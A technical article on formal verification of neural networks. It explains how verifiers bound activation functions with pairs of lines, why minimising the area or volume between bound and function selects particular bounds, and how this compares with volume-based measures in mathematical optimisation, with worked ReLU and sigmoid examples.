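# Volume as a measure of tightness for linear bounds on neural-network activations, and why bounds are chosen neuron by neuron

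## How a verifier uses linear bounds on activation functions

Neural-network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, whereas testing checks only a sample. Programs that attempt such proofs, called verifiers, can rarely analyze a large network exactly. The most scalable verifiers replace each nonlinear function in the network with two straight lines, one above the function and one below it, and analyze the lines instead. Many pairs of lines are valid, and a common rule picks the pair with the least area between line and function (or the least volume, if the function has several inputs). How much this choice matters depends on how the verifier then uses the lines.

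### Robustness as a statement about one number

Verifiers often try to prove that a network is robust to small changes in its input. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score, and it sometimes gives two nearly identical images different labels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, take a picture of a handwritten 7 and let an adversary brighten or darken every pixel by up to some small amount ε. The images the adversary can produce make up the adversarial region, and the network is robust on that region if it gives all of them the same label. Robustness is defined for a particular image and a particular ε, and a verifier that proves it has certified the image.

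Running the network on every image in the region is infeasible. The 7 comes from MNIST, a standard dataset of 784-pixel images, and even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try. Searching for a single misclassified image takes far less computation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fastened CROWN* that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the label, while a verifier gives a lower bound, and that in most cases there is a real gap between the two.

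A network is robust on a region if the score of the correct label k minus the score of any other label stays positive over the whole region. With r labels, there are r − 1 such differences. Each is a weighted sum of outputs, so the verifier can append it to the network as one more layer and treat the result as a network with a single output y. It then has to show that y > 0 everywhere on the region. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) use the same method for any linear inequality on the outputs.

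A verifier can prove that y is always positive by finding any positive number that provably lies below the minimum of y. It doesn't need to find the exact minimum.

### Why exact proof is expensive

A network alternates between affine steps, which form weighted sums of the previous layer's values and add constants, and activation functions, which transform each sum. The most familiar activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without activation functions, the whole network would be one affine function, and its minimum over a box of inputs would be easy to find from the signs of its coefficients.

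Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, attributed the difficulty to the activation functions, which make the problem non-convex. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so one can split the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it outputs 0. The problem is easy once every neuron's state is fixed, but n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Their solver puts off most of the splitting, and they used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. But the solver could still take several hours to find the smallest label-changing perturbation for one input to a network of that size, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

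Better engineering helps only up to a point, because verification is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. This means that no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hardness for claims about all inputs) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

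*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network whose weights have been perturbed by a little random noise. The difficulty of worst-case networks therefore does not rest only on delicate coincidences among the weights, which such noise would destroy. The theorem leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

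### Replacing the function by two lines

Scalable verifiers therefore give up exactness. Write z for the value that enters an activation function σ, its pre-activation. The verifier first establishes a pre-activation interval [l, u], a range that provably contains z for every input in the region. It then picks two lines such that

a_L·z + b_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ a_U·z + b_U for every z in [l, u].

A line that satisfies its half of this condition is a sound bound, and the pair is a linear relaxation of σ. The lines may cross the function outside the interval, since z never goes there. Narrow intervals are therefore valuable, because the lines have less of the curve to bound. Some networks also contain activation functions with several inputs, such as the products inside the LSTM networks used for text. For those, *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) states the same condition with planes instead of lines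 and a box of intervals, called the input box, instead of [l, u].

For ReLU, the relaxation is often exact. If l ≥ 0, the function equals z on the interval, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so in either case a single line is both the upper and lower bound. The relaxation loses precision only when the interval straddles zero. The usual upper line then joins the two endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope u/(u − l), but the choice of lower line is less obvious.

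If every line is sound, any lower bound on y that the verifier derives from the lines is also sound, and a positive bound proves the property. If the bound is negative, the network may misclassify an input in the region, or the lines may just be too far from the functions. Kern and colleagues therefore call the method "sound but incomplete" and draw no conclusion from a failed proof.

If the bounds don't prove the property, a verifier can split the problem into pieces, bound each one separately, and repeat on whatever remains unproved. This is called branch-and-bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a problem with no positive bound as unknown until such refinement, or a counterexample, settles it. Enough splitting can give a definite answer, but the worst case is again exponential, so even these verifiers benefit from linear bounds that prove more at the first attempt.

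Singh and colleagues observe that some verifiers, including Reluplex, are sound for real numbers but not for the rounded floating-point arithmetic that computers use.

### Back-substitution

The standard way to get from lines on single neurons to a bound on y is back-substitution. Zhang and colleagues use it in their verifier CROWN, and Singh and colleagues use it in theirs, DeepPoly. It starts at the output and works towards the input. To bound y from below:

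1. Write y as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Check the sign of each neuron's coefficient. Where it is positive, replace the neuron by its lower line. Where it is negative, use the upper line, because subtracting something larger gives something smaller.
3. The expression now contains pre-activations. Each of these is an affine function of the layer before, so substitute it exactly and collect terms.
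4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input region. For a box, set each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest.

The resulting minimum is the output bound. To get an upper bound on y, the verifier repeats the same steps with the two lines exchanged and takes a maximum at the end. Step 5 also needs no optimisation software for other common input regions. For example, if the inputs form a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓp norm, and the final expression is c·x + d, then its minimum is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

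This procedure is sound because the current expression never exceeds y for any input in the region. Step 3 doesn't change the expression's value, since affine layers are exact, and step 2 can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Kern and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an upper bound.

The procedure also supplies the pre-activation intervals. For the first layer, they follow directly from the input region. For each later neuron, the verifier runs the same back-substitution with that neuron as y, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. A poor line early in the network therefore loosens the final bounds both through the final substitution and by widening the intervals of later neurons. The procedure still requires only modest computation. Zhang and colleagues give the amount as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, and in 2018 they could handle a network with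 over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes linear relaxation as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

A verifier substitutes bounds back to the input, rather than pushing intervals forward through the layers, because intervals don't record that neurons depend on the same inputs. In an example from Singh and colleagues, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each neuron can reach 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4. Back-substitution adds the upper lines 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. (The true maximum is 2.) The same example also shows that one of the network's outputs always exceeds the other. Subtracting the two outputs' separate bounds puts the difference in [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values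 and so doesn't prove the claim. Back-substituting the difference as a single expression gives [1, 4], which does.

A ReLU whose input interval straddles zero lies above both 0 and z, and keeping both lower lines would describe it more tightly than keeping one. But every substitution would then have to consider both lines. Singh and colleagues count 2ᵖ possible expressions when p neurons have positive coefficients, which is why DeepPoly keeps only one lower line. A linear-programming solver could handle several lines together, but it would need much more computation. With a single line on each side, the solver is unnecessary, since Lyu and colleagues proved that back-substitution already returns the optimum of the linear program, provided both methods use the same lines throughout. Tighter results therefore require different lines, not a different way of combining the same ones.

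### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show a proof failing. It has one input x in [−1, 1.5], two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x + 2)

y = h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 1.2

The property to prove is y > 0, which is true. On this range x + 2 is never negative, so h₂ = x + 2 and y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2. This equals 0.2 − 0.5x for negative x and 0.2 + 0.5x for positive x, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at x = 0, where y = 0.2.

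Interval arithmetic misses this. The pre-activation intervals are [−1, 1.5] for h₁ and [1, 3.5] for h₂, so h₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and h₂ in [1, 3.5]. Taking the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂ gives y ≥ 0 − 0.5·3.5 + 1.2 = −0.55. No input produces both values, since h₁ = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and h₂ = 3.5 requires x = 1.5.

Back-substitution keeps track of x. The coefficient of h₂ is −0.5, which calls for an upper line, but the interval of h₂ is entirely positive and x + 2 is exact. The coefficient of h₁ is +1, which calls for a lower line. One sound choice is h₁ ≥ x, because ReLU(x) is never less than x. Substituting,

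y ≥ x − 0.5(x + 2) + 1.2 = 0.5x + 0.2.

The coefficient of x is positive, so the minimum is at x = −1, and the output bound is y ≥ −0.3. This improves on −0.55 but still fails to prove a true statement. The network's actual output at x = −1 is 0.7. The gap of 1 comes entirely from the lower line on h₁, which equals −1 at that point, while the ReLU equals 0.

The upper bound on y, by contrast, is exact. It uses the upper line on h₁, 0.6x + 0.6, which gives y ≤ 0.1x + 0.8 ≤ 0.95, the true maximum.

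Branch-and-bound would complete the proof by splitting the input range at x = 0, since h₁ is linear on each half and both halves give y ≥ 0.2. One straddling neuron produces only two cases, but a network can have thousands of such neurons, so it is better to avoid splitting. The verifier could instead use a different lower bound from h₁ ≥ x. Singh and colleagues prove that on any interval that straddles zero, every line λx with λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. Each of these lines is therefore a sound lower bound, and the verifier has to choose one.

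## What the volume criterion measures, and its closed form

If one sound upper line lies on or below another over the whole pre-activation interval, it is the tighter bound. But two sound lines usually cross, so each is closer to the activation function on part of the interval. Comparing them then requires a single number, typically an area or, for functions with several inputs, a volume.

### The definition

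A verifier ultimately needs a precise result for the whole network, such as narrow intervals on its outputs. Paulsen and Wang regard this as the ideal meaning of tightness, but any such measure involves every neuron in the network, and they consider it impractical to compute. They follow common practice and use local tightness instead, which depends only on one activation function and its input box. They define an upper bound as tight if the volume below it is as small as possible, and a lower bound as tight if the volume below it is as large as possible.

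To state this exactly, let z = (z₁, …, z_d) stand for the inputs of the activation function σ, and let B be the input box, on which each zᵢ runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. An upper bound is a plane g(z) = c·z + c₀, with one coefficient in c for each input. The task is to choose c and c₀ so as to

minimise ∫_B g(z) dz, subject to g(z) ≥ σ(z) for every z in B.

The integral is signed, so any part of the plane below height zero counts as negative volume. For a lower bound, one maximises the same integral subject to g(z) ≤ σ(z).

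The activation function appears only in the constraint, which may look odd for a measure of how closely a plane fits it. A more natural quantity is the gap volume, the integral of the distance between plane and function. For a sound upper bound this is

∫_B (g(z) − σ(z)) dz = ∫_B g(z) dz − ∫_B σ(z) dz.

The last term is a constant, because the function and the box are fixed before the verifier chooses a plane g. Subtracting it from every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate scores lowest. For a lower bound, the gap volume is ∫σ − ∫g, which is smallest when ∫g is largest. The two definitions therefore agree for both upper and lower bounds. The total volume between the upper and lower planes is the sum of the two gap volumes, so the verifier can choose each plane independently.

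Paulsen and Wang mention in a footnote that they also tried minimising the gap volume and got almost identical results. With exact arithmetic and exactly sound planes, the two objectives have the same minimisers, so the small differences probably came from the computation. Their program LinSyn first fits a plane to a finite sample of points, and this plane can fall below the function between those points. Where it does, |g − σ| no longer equals g − σ, and the two objectives can differ slightly. If several planes tie for the least volume, a solver may also return a different one each time.

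### The closed form

The integral of a plane over a box has a simple formula. Write V for the volume of the box, which is the product of the widths uᵢ − lᵢ, and m for its centre, with coordinates mᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2. Splitting the integral into its terms gives

∫_B (c·z + c₀) dz = Σᵢ cᵢ ∫_B zᵢ dz + c₀V.

In the i-th term, integrating over each of the other inputs just multiplies by that input's width. Integrating over zᵢ itself gives (uᵢ² − lᵢ²)/2, which equals (uᵢ − lᵢ)·mᵢ. The product of all these factors is V·mᵢ, and therefore

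∫_B g(z) dz = V·(c·m + c₀) = V·g(m).

The volume under a plane over a box is the volume of the box times the height of the plane at the box's centre. With one input, this is the rule that the area of a trapezoid is its width times its height at the midpoint. In their 2023 paper on *SOL*, a program for computing such bounds, Biktairov and Deshmukh prove the same formula for any bounded convex region, with the centre of mass in place of the box's centre.

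Paulsen and Wang give a longer expression for the same integral and omit the proof. In the present notation, and with its indices corrected, it reads

Σᵢ ½cᵢ · Πⱼ (uⱼ^(1+[i=j]) − lⱼ^(1+[i=j])) + c₀ · Πⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ),

where [i=j] is 1 if i and j are equal and 0 otherwise, and both indices run from 1 to d. The factor with j = i is uᵢ² − lᵢ², and every other factor is a width, so the i-th term equals cᵢmᵢV, as above. In the printed version, the factors of the first product carry the index i where they need j, and the indices start at 0. The slip does no harm to a function of one input, but it changes the answer for two. On the box [0, 1] × [0, 3], the correct multiplier of c₁ is 1.5, and the printed product, counted from 1, gives 0.5, because it uses the width of the first input twice and ignores the second.

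Both forms are linear in the coefficients c and c₀, and so is the soundness condition c·z + c₀ ≥ σ(z) at any given point z. Finding the least-volume bound is therefore almost a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to finitely many linear inequalities and for which fast solvers exist. However, soundness imposes an inequality at every point of the box, so there are infinitely many. For a convex function, it is enough to check the corners, since a plane that is on or above the function at every corner is on or above it throughout the box. For other functions, LinSyn and SOL impose the condition at sample points and then correct the result.

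The closed form also shows that a plane's slope does not in itself affect the volume, because tilting the plane about its point above the centre raises one side exactly as much as it lowers the other. The choice of slope is therefore limited only by the need to keep the bound sound.

### Which bounds have the least volume

Minimising the volume means lowering the plane at the centre m of the box as far as possible while keeping the bound sound. Biktairov and Deshmukh found this limit using the concave envelope of σ, written σ̂, which is the lowest concave function that lies on or above σ everywhere on the box. For a function of one input, the envelope looks like a string pulled taut over the graph, following it over some stretches and bridging the dips with straight segments. They proved that a sound linear upper bound g has the least volume exactly when g(m) = σ̂(m).

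The proof has five steps.

1. By the closed form, the gap volume of g is V·g(m) minus a constant. The least-volume bound is therefore the sound bound with the lowest height at m.
2. Every linear function is concave. If g lies on or above σ throughout the box, it is one of the concave functions above σ, and σ̂ is the lowest of those, so g also lies on or above σ̂. Conversely, anything on or above σ̂ is on or above σ. Bounding σ and bounding its envelope are the same problem.
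3. It follows that g(m) ≥ σ̂(m) for every sound g. No sound bound can have a gap volume smaller than V·σ̂(m) − ∫σ.
4. Some sound bound reaches this limit. At any interior point of its domain, a concave function has a supporting plane, which touches it at that point and lies on or above it everywhere else. The centre of a box is an interior point, so there is a supporting plane at m. Step 2 makes it sound, and its height at m is σ̂(m).
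5. The lowest possible height at the centre is therefore exactly σ̂(m). A sound bound with that height has the least volume, and a sound bound with any greater height does not. ∎

The same argument applies to lower bounds if we replace σ with −σ. A sound lower plane has the least gap volume exactly when it meets the convex envelope of σ at the centre. The convex envelope is the highest convex function on or below σ.

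If σ is concave and differentiable on the box, it is its own concave envelope, and the best upper bound is the tangent plane at the centre. Computing this plane takes only one function value and one gradient. If σ is a convex function of one input, its concave envelope is the chord joining the two ends of its graph, which is also the best upper bound.

The theorem determines the best bound's height at the centre, but not always its slope. If the envelope is smooth at the centre, only one plane supports it there. If it has a kink there, many planes do, and they all give the same least volume. This happens with the lower lines λz of a ReLU on an interval symmetric about zero.

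### A worked example with the sigmoid

Paulsen and Wang illustrate their method on the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with the pre-activation interval [−1, 3.5], which has width 4.5 and centre 1.25. The theorem gives the exact answer for this example.

The sigmoid is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. Its concave envelope starts as a straight segment from the left end of the graph, at height 0.269, touches the curve tangentially at about z = 0.488, and follows the sigmoid from there. The centre, z = 1.25, lies to the right of 0.488, so the envelope's height there is σ(1.25) = 0.777, and the least-volume upper bound is the tangent at that point. Its slope is σ(1.25)·(1 − σ(1.25)) = 0.173, so the line is 0.173z + 0.561.

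The lower bound is the chord between the two ends of the graph, which rises from 0.269 to 0.971 with slope 0.156. The sigmoid's slope at z = −1 is 0.197, so the curve starts out above the chord, and it stays above until they meet again at z = 3.5. The chord is therefore the convex envelope. Since it is also a straight line, it is the least-volume lower bound, 0.156z + 0.425. Its height at the centre is 0.620.

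The area between the two lines is 4.5 × (0.777 − 0.620), or about 0.71. The area under the sigmoid is ln(1 + e^3.5) − ln(1 + e^−1) = 3.216, so about 0.28 of the 0.71 lies above the curve and 0.43 below it.

Other sound upper lines do worse, in the order of their heights at the centre:

| Upper line on [−1, 3.5] | Height at 1.25 | Gap area | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the centre, 0.173z + 0.561 | 0.777 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
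| Line through the left end, tangent at 0.488, 0.236z + 0.505 | 0.799 | 0.380 | 0.084 |
| Tangent at the right end, 0.028z + 0.871 | 0.907 | 0.864 | 0.192 |
| Constant, 0.971 | 0.971 | 1.152 | 0.256 |

The first two lines cross at about z = 0.90. To the left of that point, the second line is closer to the sigmoid. It touches the sigmoid at z = −1, where the tangent at the centre is 0.119 too high. At the right end of the interval, the second line is 0.359 too high and the tangent at the centre is only 0.196 too high. Neither line is tighter everywhere, so the criterion compares them by adding up the gains and losses over the interval.

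Paulsen and Wang's numbers for this example need correcting. They give 6.625 as the multiplier of the slope in their objective, but it should be 4.5 × 1.25 = 5.625. Their solution, 0.104z + 0.649, also falls below the sigmoid at 1.5 and 2.75, two of the four sample points that should constrain it. With the right multiplier, the linear program over their four points (−1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75) gives 0.204z + 0.511. The height of this line at the centre is 0.766, which is too low for any sound bound, so the line must fall below the sigmoid somewhere. It does so between the sample points, by up to 0.016. Raising the line by 0.016 makes it sound, with a gap area of 0.305 compared with the optimal 0.281.

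### The gap as an average

Dividing the gap volume by V gives the expected distance between the bound and the function when z is equally likely to be anywhere in the box. The last column of the table shows this average.

Real pre-activations are rarely distributed uniformly over their interval. Each one is a weighted sum of many values from the previous layer, and such sums tend to cluster. The interval usually comes from earlier relaxations and may be too wide, in which case values near its ends never occur. For a function of several inputs, a uniform distribution over the box also treats the inputs as independent, although in a network they all depend on the same image or sentence.

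Only the mean of the distribution affects how the bounds rank, however. Suppose that z follows any distribution on the box, with mean μ. The expected height of a plane is its height at the mean, so the average gap of an upper bound g is g(μ) minus the expected value of σ(z), and that expected value is the same for every plane. Any distribution with its mean at the centre of the box, even one tightly bunched there, therefore ranks all bounds exactly as the uniform one does. If the mean is elsewhere, the planes that touch the envelope above it rank highest. If the sigmoid's pre-activation averaged 0.25 rather than 1.25, the second line in the table would be the best one.

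Taking an average at all is harder to justify. When the input region is a box, the output bound depends only on the box's worst corner, however small the gaps are at typical inputs. In the network with two hidden neurons, all the looseness in the failed proof came from the gap of one ReLU at x = −1, an endpoint of its interval.

### Volume and mean width in mathematical optimisation

Researchers in mathematical optimisation compared relaxations by volume well before anyone applied the idea to neural-network verification. A solver often replaces a non-convex set of allowed solutions with a larger convex set, because the optimum over the larger set is easier to find and gives a bound on the true one. The larger set is a relaxation in the same sense as the region between a verifier's two lines. *Geometric comparison of combinatorial polytopes* (Lee and Morris, discussion paper 1992, journal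 article 1994) defined a distance between two polytopes (bodies with flat faces) in terms of their volumes, and applied it to several classical problems, including fixed-charge problems, in which using a facility at all incurs a set cost.

Speakman and Lee (2015), in *Quantifying Double McCormick*, credit that work with the first proposal to compare relaxations by volume. One of its results was that a weak formulation of the facility-location problem is very close in volume to a strong one when there are few facilities and many customers. In later computations for that situation, with a convex objective, the weak formulation performed better inside branch-and-bound, so the small difference in volume had correctly indicated that the extra tightness wasn't worth the added computation.

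Speakman and Lee then applied volume to small functions, which is much closer to the verifier's problem. Global optimisation solvers break a complicated formula into simple functions of a few variables and relax each one separately, as a verifier does with neurons. For a product of two variables on a box, the four McCormick inequalities describe the tightest convex relaxation exactly. For a product of three, many solvers apply the inequalities twice, first to two of the variables and then to their product and the third variable. The three possible choices of first pair give different relaxations.

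Speakman and Lee derived exact volumes for all three relaxations, and for the convex hull (the tightest convex relaxation), in terms of the six interval endpoints. Their formulas cover non-negative intervals and show which pair to multiply first. Suppose two variables range over [0, 1] and the third over [a, b], with a ≥ 0. Multiplying the two [0, 1] variables first gives the hull exactly. Either of the other orders gives a relaxation whose volume exceeds the hull's by a(b − a)²/(8b). For a fixed b, this excess is greatest at a = b/3, where it is one seventh of the hull's volume.

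Makhoul and Speakman (2025), in *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph of a Trilinear Monomial*, extended the hull formula to intervals that include negative numbers. In their example, with intervals [3, 7], [−2, 4] and [−3, −1], the hull has volume 960, and the three double-McCormick relaxations have volumes of about 1,170, 1,181 and 1,184. They also trace the term "convexity gap" to work by Cafieri and colleagues in 2012. The convexity gap is the volume between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The verifier's total gap volume is the same quantity, but with bounds that must be linear. With the tightest convex and concave bounds, the convexity gap equals the volume of the hull. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the hull has an area of about 0.44, while the best pair of straight lines encloses 0.71 because only one line is allowed on each side.

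Researchers still use volume to compare much larger polytopes, where the ranking can depend on problem size. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (Avis, Devroye and Deza, 2026) compares two standard relaxations of the cut polytope, which represents the ways of dividing a graph's n vertices into two groups. The metric polytope has the smaller volume for small n, but the elliptope does for large n, and the crossover is estimated to be near n = 13.

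Speakman and Lee say that using volume assumes the optimal solution is equally likely to be anywhere in the relaxation. They find this reasonable for a measure that must apply to all kinds of nonlinear problems, but warn that it can mislead. For example, when a set of integer points is relaxed and only linear objectives matter, the solutions concentrate on the boundary and better measures are available. The same concern applies to verifiers, because back-substitution gives the optimum of a linear program and its worst case therefore also lies on the boundary of the relaxation.

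An alternative measure, mean width, is defined directly in terms of linear objectives. The width of a body in a given direction is the difference between the largest and smallest values that a linear objective pointing in that direction takes on the body, and the mean width is the average over all directions. The volume of a ball determines its mean width, but a long thin body can have a large mean width and a small volume. The mean width of a convex figure in the plane is its perimeter divided by π, so a square with side 1 has mean width 1.27, while a 10-by-0.1 rectangle has the same area and a mean width of 6.43.

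Volume still has practical advantages. It often has a closed form. Changing the units on one axis also multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, whereas a ranking by mean width can change. For the sigmoid, pairing each upper line in the table with the chord gives four regions that area and mean width rank in the same order. Their mean widths are 3.00, 3.04, 3.07 and 3.11. The differences are small because most of each region's perimeter comes from the length of the interval, which is the same for every choice of line.

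Speakman, Yu and Lee (2016), in *Experimental validation of volume-based comparison for double-McCormick relaxations*, tested whether volume predicts width. They hoped that the relaxations are "round enough" for a small volume to go with a small mean width. They took sums of 20 products of three variables, with random coefficients, and relaxed every product in a sum the same way, using either the hull or one of the three double-McCormick relaxations. For each kind of relaxation, they calculated the difference between the sum's maximum and minimum, averaged over 100,000 sets of coefficients. They repeated this for 30 random choices of the variables' intervals in each of three scenarios, in which each variable appeared in ten, three and two of the products respectively.

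The averages mostly followed the order that the volume formulas predict. In the scenario with the most overlap between products, Speakman and colleagues found a close linear relation between the average width and a sum of fourth roots of the volumes (the fourth root turns a four-dimensional volume into a length), and an even closer one for differences between pairs of relaxations. Exceptions were most common when each variable appeared in only two products, where the relaxation with the largest volume occasionally did slightly better than the other two double-McCormick versions. But the differences in width were also much smaller there, and they would vanish if no two products shared a variable.

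These results support volume as a predictor of the average range over objectives in random directions. In a verifier, however, the weights of the later layers determine the objective, and therefore which of a neuron's two lines the proof relies on. A pair of lines can have the smallest total area and still be loose on the side that a particular proof uses.

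## Which bounds the criterion selects for common functions

By the centre rule, an upper bound has the least volume when it meets the function's concave envelope at the centre of the input box, and a lower bound when it meets the convex envelope there. For the functions that networks use most, the envelopes are simple enough to give explicit bounds. Some of these match the bounds that existing verifiers get from hand-designed rules, and others have less volume. Often several bounds share the least volume, and a proof can succeed with one of them and fail with another.

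### ReLU

ReLU is convex, so on an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, its best upper line is the chord that verifiers already use. The chord and the function enclose a triangle with area −lu/2.

A convex function is its own convex envelope, so the best lower line has to touch ReLU at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2. If m is positive, the only sound line that does so is y = z. If m is negative, it is y = 0. If m is zero, the midpoint falls on the kink, and every line λz with λ between 0 and 1 qualifies. The gap area below ReLU for slope λ is

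½·[(1 − λ)u² + λl²].

The area is linear in λ, so an intermediate slope never gives a smaller area than both extremes. On [−1, 1.5], the area is 0.5 for slope 1, 0.8125 for slope 0.5 and 1.125 for slope 0. The criterion therefore selects y = z, the line that failed to prove the true statement about the network with two hidden neurons.

CROWN and DeepPoly both follow this rule. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimise the area. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly compares the whole area between the upper and lower lines, which is ½u(u − l) for slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for slope 1, and uses the slope that gives the smaller area. The upper line is the same for both slopes, so this amounts to the same comparison. The two verifiers differ only when u = −l, where CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0.

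Even this difference can decide a proof. In the DeepPoly example with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], the first two hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both have the pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The difference between the network's outputs works out to 1 + ReLU(h₁ + h₂). With slope 0, the verifier finds that h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0, so the outer ReLU is exact and the difference is at least 1. With slope 1, the lower bound on h₁ + h₂ is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The outer ReLU then has the interval [−2, 3], its own least-area lower line is y = z, and back-substitution shows only that the difference is at least −1. The lines for h₁ and h₂ have the same area either way, but only DeepPoly's choice completes the proof. (A verifier could also rescue the other choice by separately noting that a ReLU is never negative.)

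Zhang and colleagues tested their rule against Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier whose lower line is always parallel to the chord. For each image, they used binary search to find the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. On a four-layer network for MNIST, CROWN's average radius over 100 images was 19–21% larger than Fast-Lin's, depending on the norm. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it was 26% larger. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

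### Parallel lines

Some verifiers require the two lines to be parallel. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which represents the possible values of a layer by a zonotope. Each neuron has one linear expression in shared noise variables, each ranging over an interval within [−1, 1]. To pass a neuron through ReLU, DeepZ multiplies its expression by a slope λ, adds a constant, and adds a new noise variable to cover the error. The error term has the same size everywhere on the neuron's input interval, so the upper and lower lines have the same slope.

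When two parallel lines of slope λ bound ReLU on [l, u], the parallelogram between them has area (1 − λ)u(u − l) for λ up to u/(u − l), and λ(−l)(u − l) for larger λ. The first expression falls as λ rises and the second grows, so the area reaches its minimum of −lu at λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. On [−1, 1.5], this gives slope 0.6 and area 1.5, half of it above ReLU and half below. If the two lines can have different slopes, the minimum area is 1.25. In general, the best parallel lines enclose 2·max(u, −l)/(u − l) times the area of the best pair with separate slopes. This ratio is 1 on a symmetric interval, where a lower line of slope 0.5 ties for best, and approaches 2 when the interval lies almost entirely on one side of zero.

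The advantage of a zonotope is speed. DeepZ carries its expressions forward through the network without back-substitution, and the time for each ReLU is proportional to the number of noise variables. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. They considered minimising the volume of the entire zonotope instead of the area at each neuron, but rejected this because it would take too much computation and the verifier could no longer treat neurons separately.

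### S-shaped functions

The sigmoid, tanh and arctan are S-shaped, meaning they are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), Henriksen and Lomuscio derived the least-area lines for all such functions and used them in their verifier, VeriNet.

As for any concave or convex function, the best upper line is the tangent at the midpoint if l ≥ 0 and the chord if u ≤ 0. When the interval straddles zero, the answer depends on the line that starts at the left end of the graph and just touches the curve further right. It touches at the point d > 0 where

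(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

The concave envelope follows this line up to d and the curve after that. If d ≥ u, the interval ends before the line can touch, and the best upper line is the chord. If d < u and the midpoint is left of d, the envelope is straight at the midpoint, and the best bound is the line through the left end. If the midpoint is right of d, the best bound is the tangent at the midpoint.

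The touching point depends only on l. For the sigmoid with l = −3, it is d = 1.264, and all three kinds of line occur as u increases:

| Interval | Midpoint | Least-area upper line | Height at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 1] | −1 | Chord, 0.171z + 0.560 | 0.389 |
| [−3, 3] | 0 | Line through the left end, 0.172z + 0.563 | 0.563 |
| [−3, 6] | 1.5 | Tangent at the midpoint, 0.149z + 0.594 | 0.818 |

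The chord is best up to u = 1.264, and the tangent at the midpoint takes over at about u = 5.53.

Henriksen and Lomuscio reach the same result by calculus. Let A(t) be the gap area of the tangent at a point t. Differentiating gives

A′(t) = σ″(t)·(u − l)·(m − t).

For positive t, σ″ is negative, so the area shrinks until t reaches m and grows afterwards. The best point is therefore (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to the midpoint m = (l + u)/2. If the tangent at m cuts through the curve near the left end, the best sound tangent is the one at d, the sound tangent point closest to m.

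The chord is sound if its slope is at most σ′(u), and a tangent on the concave side is sound if it is on or above the curve at l. The equation for d has no closed-form solution, so VeriNet approximates d iteratively. It starts at u and repeatedly moves to the point where the curve's slope equals that of the line from the left end to the previous point. On [−3, 3], the sequence is 3, 1.482, 1.270, 1.264. Every point lies to the right of d and gives a sound tangent, so VeriNet can stop after any number of steps. Lower lines follow from the symmetry of the curve.

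CROWN's rule for these functions is nearly the same. When the interval straddles zero, Zhang and colleagues use the line through the endpoint, or the chord if that line would touch the curve outside the interval. They never switch to the tangent at the midpoint. On [−1, 3.5], the interval of the earlier sigmoid example, they therefore use the line through the left end, whose gap area is 35% larger than the minimum. When the whole interval is on the concave side, they allow a tangent at any point, including the midpoint.

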